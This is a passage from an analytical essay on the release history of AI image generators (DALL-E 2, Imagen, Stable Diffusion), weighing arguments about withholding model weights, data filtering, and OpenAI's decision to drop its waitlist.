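Delay can reduce harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If releasing a model leads to a steady stream of abuse, postponing the release by four and a half months spares the people whom abusers would have targeted in those months. OpenAI can claim some credit for this, since people could have started fine-tuning DALL-E 2 in April 2022 if the company had released the weights. The credit is limited because OpenAI had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, and abusers would therefore have had to teach DALL-E 2 more than they later had to teach Stable Diffusion.

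The larger benefits of delay depend on people using the time, and the companies did not always let them. Farid asked Google for access to its generator for forensic analysis, which could have helped people recognise its pictures, but Google refused. If a company withholds a model to give society time to prepare, it makes little sense to deny access to people who are trying to do so.

### Does OpenAI share the blame?

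Casper and colleagues argue that OpenAI's demonstration and paper undid the benefit of withholding the weights. They say that publishing a model's training details "totally annuls" any other attempt to restrict access, because a system is only as restricted as its least restricted part.

Casper and colleagues also think OpenAI should have foreseen the copies, since other developers had already responded to GPT-3, its text generator, with an open model called BLOOM. OpenAI's report on DALL-E 2's risks barely mentioned the possibility. Casper and colleagues argue that a company is responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of what it releases, so they conclude that OpenAI and Stability AI share responsibility for the harm. In a longer version of the essay, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, they add that OpenAI's terms of use bound its customers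 but not Stability AI, which had trained its own model.

Casper and colleagues propose three conditions for releasing a system. Developers should build it for a narrow purpose and make it hard to adapt to others. They should limit access, if necessary by keeping the method secret. They should also set out the drawbacks and benefits in full and explain why the benefits are greater. Casper and colleagues saw little social benefit in image generators beyond entertainment, so they think DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both failed the last condition. A reader replied that game developers, interior designers and other professionals were starting to rely on image generators, that free software reaches people who cannot pay for a service, and that the law should deal with the harms.

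The essay's causal argument is weak because Stable Diffusion's design was public before DALL-E 2. "Totally annuls" is also too strong, because volunteers who had detailed papers still waited a long time for good weights. Casper and colleagues also list the secrecy of the architecture among OpenAI's safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint that the paper revealed too much.

The essay's criticism of OpenAI's foresight is more convincing. OpenAI could have expected an open rival without knowing who would release it, and some of its own researchers could see competitors catching up. It could have said in advance how useful its safeguards would be once people had an alternative. But failing to plan for a rival is a lesser fault than creating one, and the essay tends to treat the two as the same.

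### Openness or careless choices?

Kamachee and colleagues trace most of the harm to a few developers' decisions to train models on sexual pictures and release the weights without lasting safeguards. They count safety research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open models, and do not conclude that these models do more harm than good. Their best evidence is the drop in sexual use of Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data Stability AI had filtered, although part of the drop occurred because people made little use of version 2 for any purpose.

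If Kamachee and colleagues are right, developers could have released filtered models instead of withholding them or releasing them unfiltered. OpenAI had done this with GLIDE eight months before Stable Diffusion came out, but the filtering greatly reduced the model's quality. Researchers have since developed ways to remove a trained model's ability to generate sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on such material. None of the ten open video model developers in their study reported testing whether fine-tuning could undo their safeguards.

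Farid objects that one careless developer is enough to defeat withholding. When Stability AI filtered its data, many users kept the older version. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer that small obstacles still stop many people, particularly teenagers with little technical skill. They draw a comparison with online piracy, citing research that legal sales rise by 11–14% when search engines remove links to pirated material.

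The comparison with film piracy is imperfect because people who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a sexual fake of a classmate has no legal substitute and may search harder. Still, the people who made such pictures in schools mostly used ready-made apps. Careful developers can make those apps harder to build and find, though they cannot remove the old models from people's computers.

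### Did Stable Diffusion end DALL-E 2's waiting list?

OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. In its announcement, OpenAI said that learning from real use had improved its safety systems enough to allow wider access. It did not mention competitors.

Press coverage linked OpenAI's decision to drop the DALL-E waitlist to the rise of rival generators. The Verge, in *AI art image generator DALL-E access waitlist scrapped*, wrote that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had drawn attention away from DALL-E because they were easier to access, and VentureBeat also presented the decision in the context of their growth. The Post wrote that such upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example. The Algorithmic Bridge made the strongest claim, naming the move towards open source as one of the reasons OpenAI acted when it did. SiliconANGLE's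 *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) instead repeated OpenAI's safety explanation and noted that the rivals had weaker filters.

OpenAI began widening access to DALL-E 2 before Stable Diffusion was available. In May, Jang had written that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. At up to 1,000 people a week, it would have added at most 9,000 by 20 July. That day, OpenAI announced that it would invite a million more, three weeks before Stability AI offered its model even to researchers. By the time OpenAI dropped the waitlist in late September, DALL-E 2 already had 1.5 million active users.

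Stable Diffusion could still have influenced the last step. In July, LAist reported that it was unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully open to the public. But other explanations fit the same dates. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI officials had worried that too many users at once would overwhelm the company's servers, so it may have been waiting for more capacity. Midjourney, a closed model, had become available to the public in mid-July, so competition could have pushed OpenAI even without an open model. Google also faced competition from Stable Diffusion and was still refusing to release Imagen in late September, though it had no paid image service to protect.

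OpenAI's change to its rules on faces raises the same question. About a week before dropping its waitlist, OpenAI began letting users upload and edit photographs with realistic faces, which it had refused to allow in July. Farid pointed out that OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on recognisable people shortly after Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI again credited better safety systems. But it had already begun to relax its rules in June, before Stable Diffusion's release, when it let users share photorealistic faces.

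Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's explanation without error rates for the filters. Most plausibly, OpenAI already meant to open DALL-E 2 to the public, and open and closed rivals gave it a reason to hurry.

### If OpenAI and Google had stayed silent

OpenAI and Google withheld their models but described them publicly. If Casper and colleagues are right, complete silence would have delayed open copies for longer. The length of the extra delay would have depended on when the silence began and what it covered.

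| What the companies kept secret | What open developers would have lacked | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and Imagen | Google's findings on text encoders, and some of the public excitement | Stable Diffusion somewhat later or weaker, and no DeepFloyd IF as we know it |
| The original DALL-E as well | The model that DALL-E mini copied and whose data LAION set out to replace | No DALL-E mini, and probably a later start for LAION |
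| CLIP and OpenAI's diffusion code as well | LAION's filter, Stable Diffusion's text encoder and some of its code | The longest delay |

If OpenAI and Google had kept silent only about DALL-E 2 and Imagen, it would have been too late to stop open development. Stable Diffusion built on earlier work by CompVis and Runway, as ActuIA notes, and both their method and LAION's data were already public. Open developers mainly still needed money for the final training run.

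Without the excitement over DALL-E 2, Stability AI might have paid for that run later or made it smaller. The delay could plausibly have been several months but not several years, because many companies could have afforded the run and CompVis's April 2022 model had already shown that the method worked. Midjourney and the Chinese company Baidu also released generators in July 2022, though Casper and colleagues regard Midjourney as another copy of DALL-E 2, so it might have appeared later too.

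Saying nothing would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI's system card and its account of its data filtering gave outsiders an early description of the risks and some remedies. Without them, the public might have learned about these generators' abilities from a less cautious company.

If OpenAI had also kept the original DALL-E secret, the idea behind it would probably still have become public within months. CogView's developers, who say they arrived at a very similar design independently, published theirs in May 2021. DALL-E mini would not have existed, but Stable Diffusion did not depend on it.

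Withholding CLIP would have made the most difference. CompVis could have done without it as a text encoder, since its April model used one its researchers had trained. But LAION had no comparable tool for checking billions of captions. Researchers also used CLIP for many purposes besides image generation, so withholding it would have hindered much harmless work.
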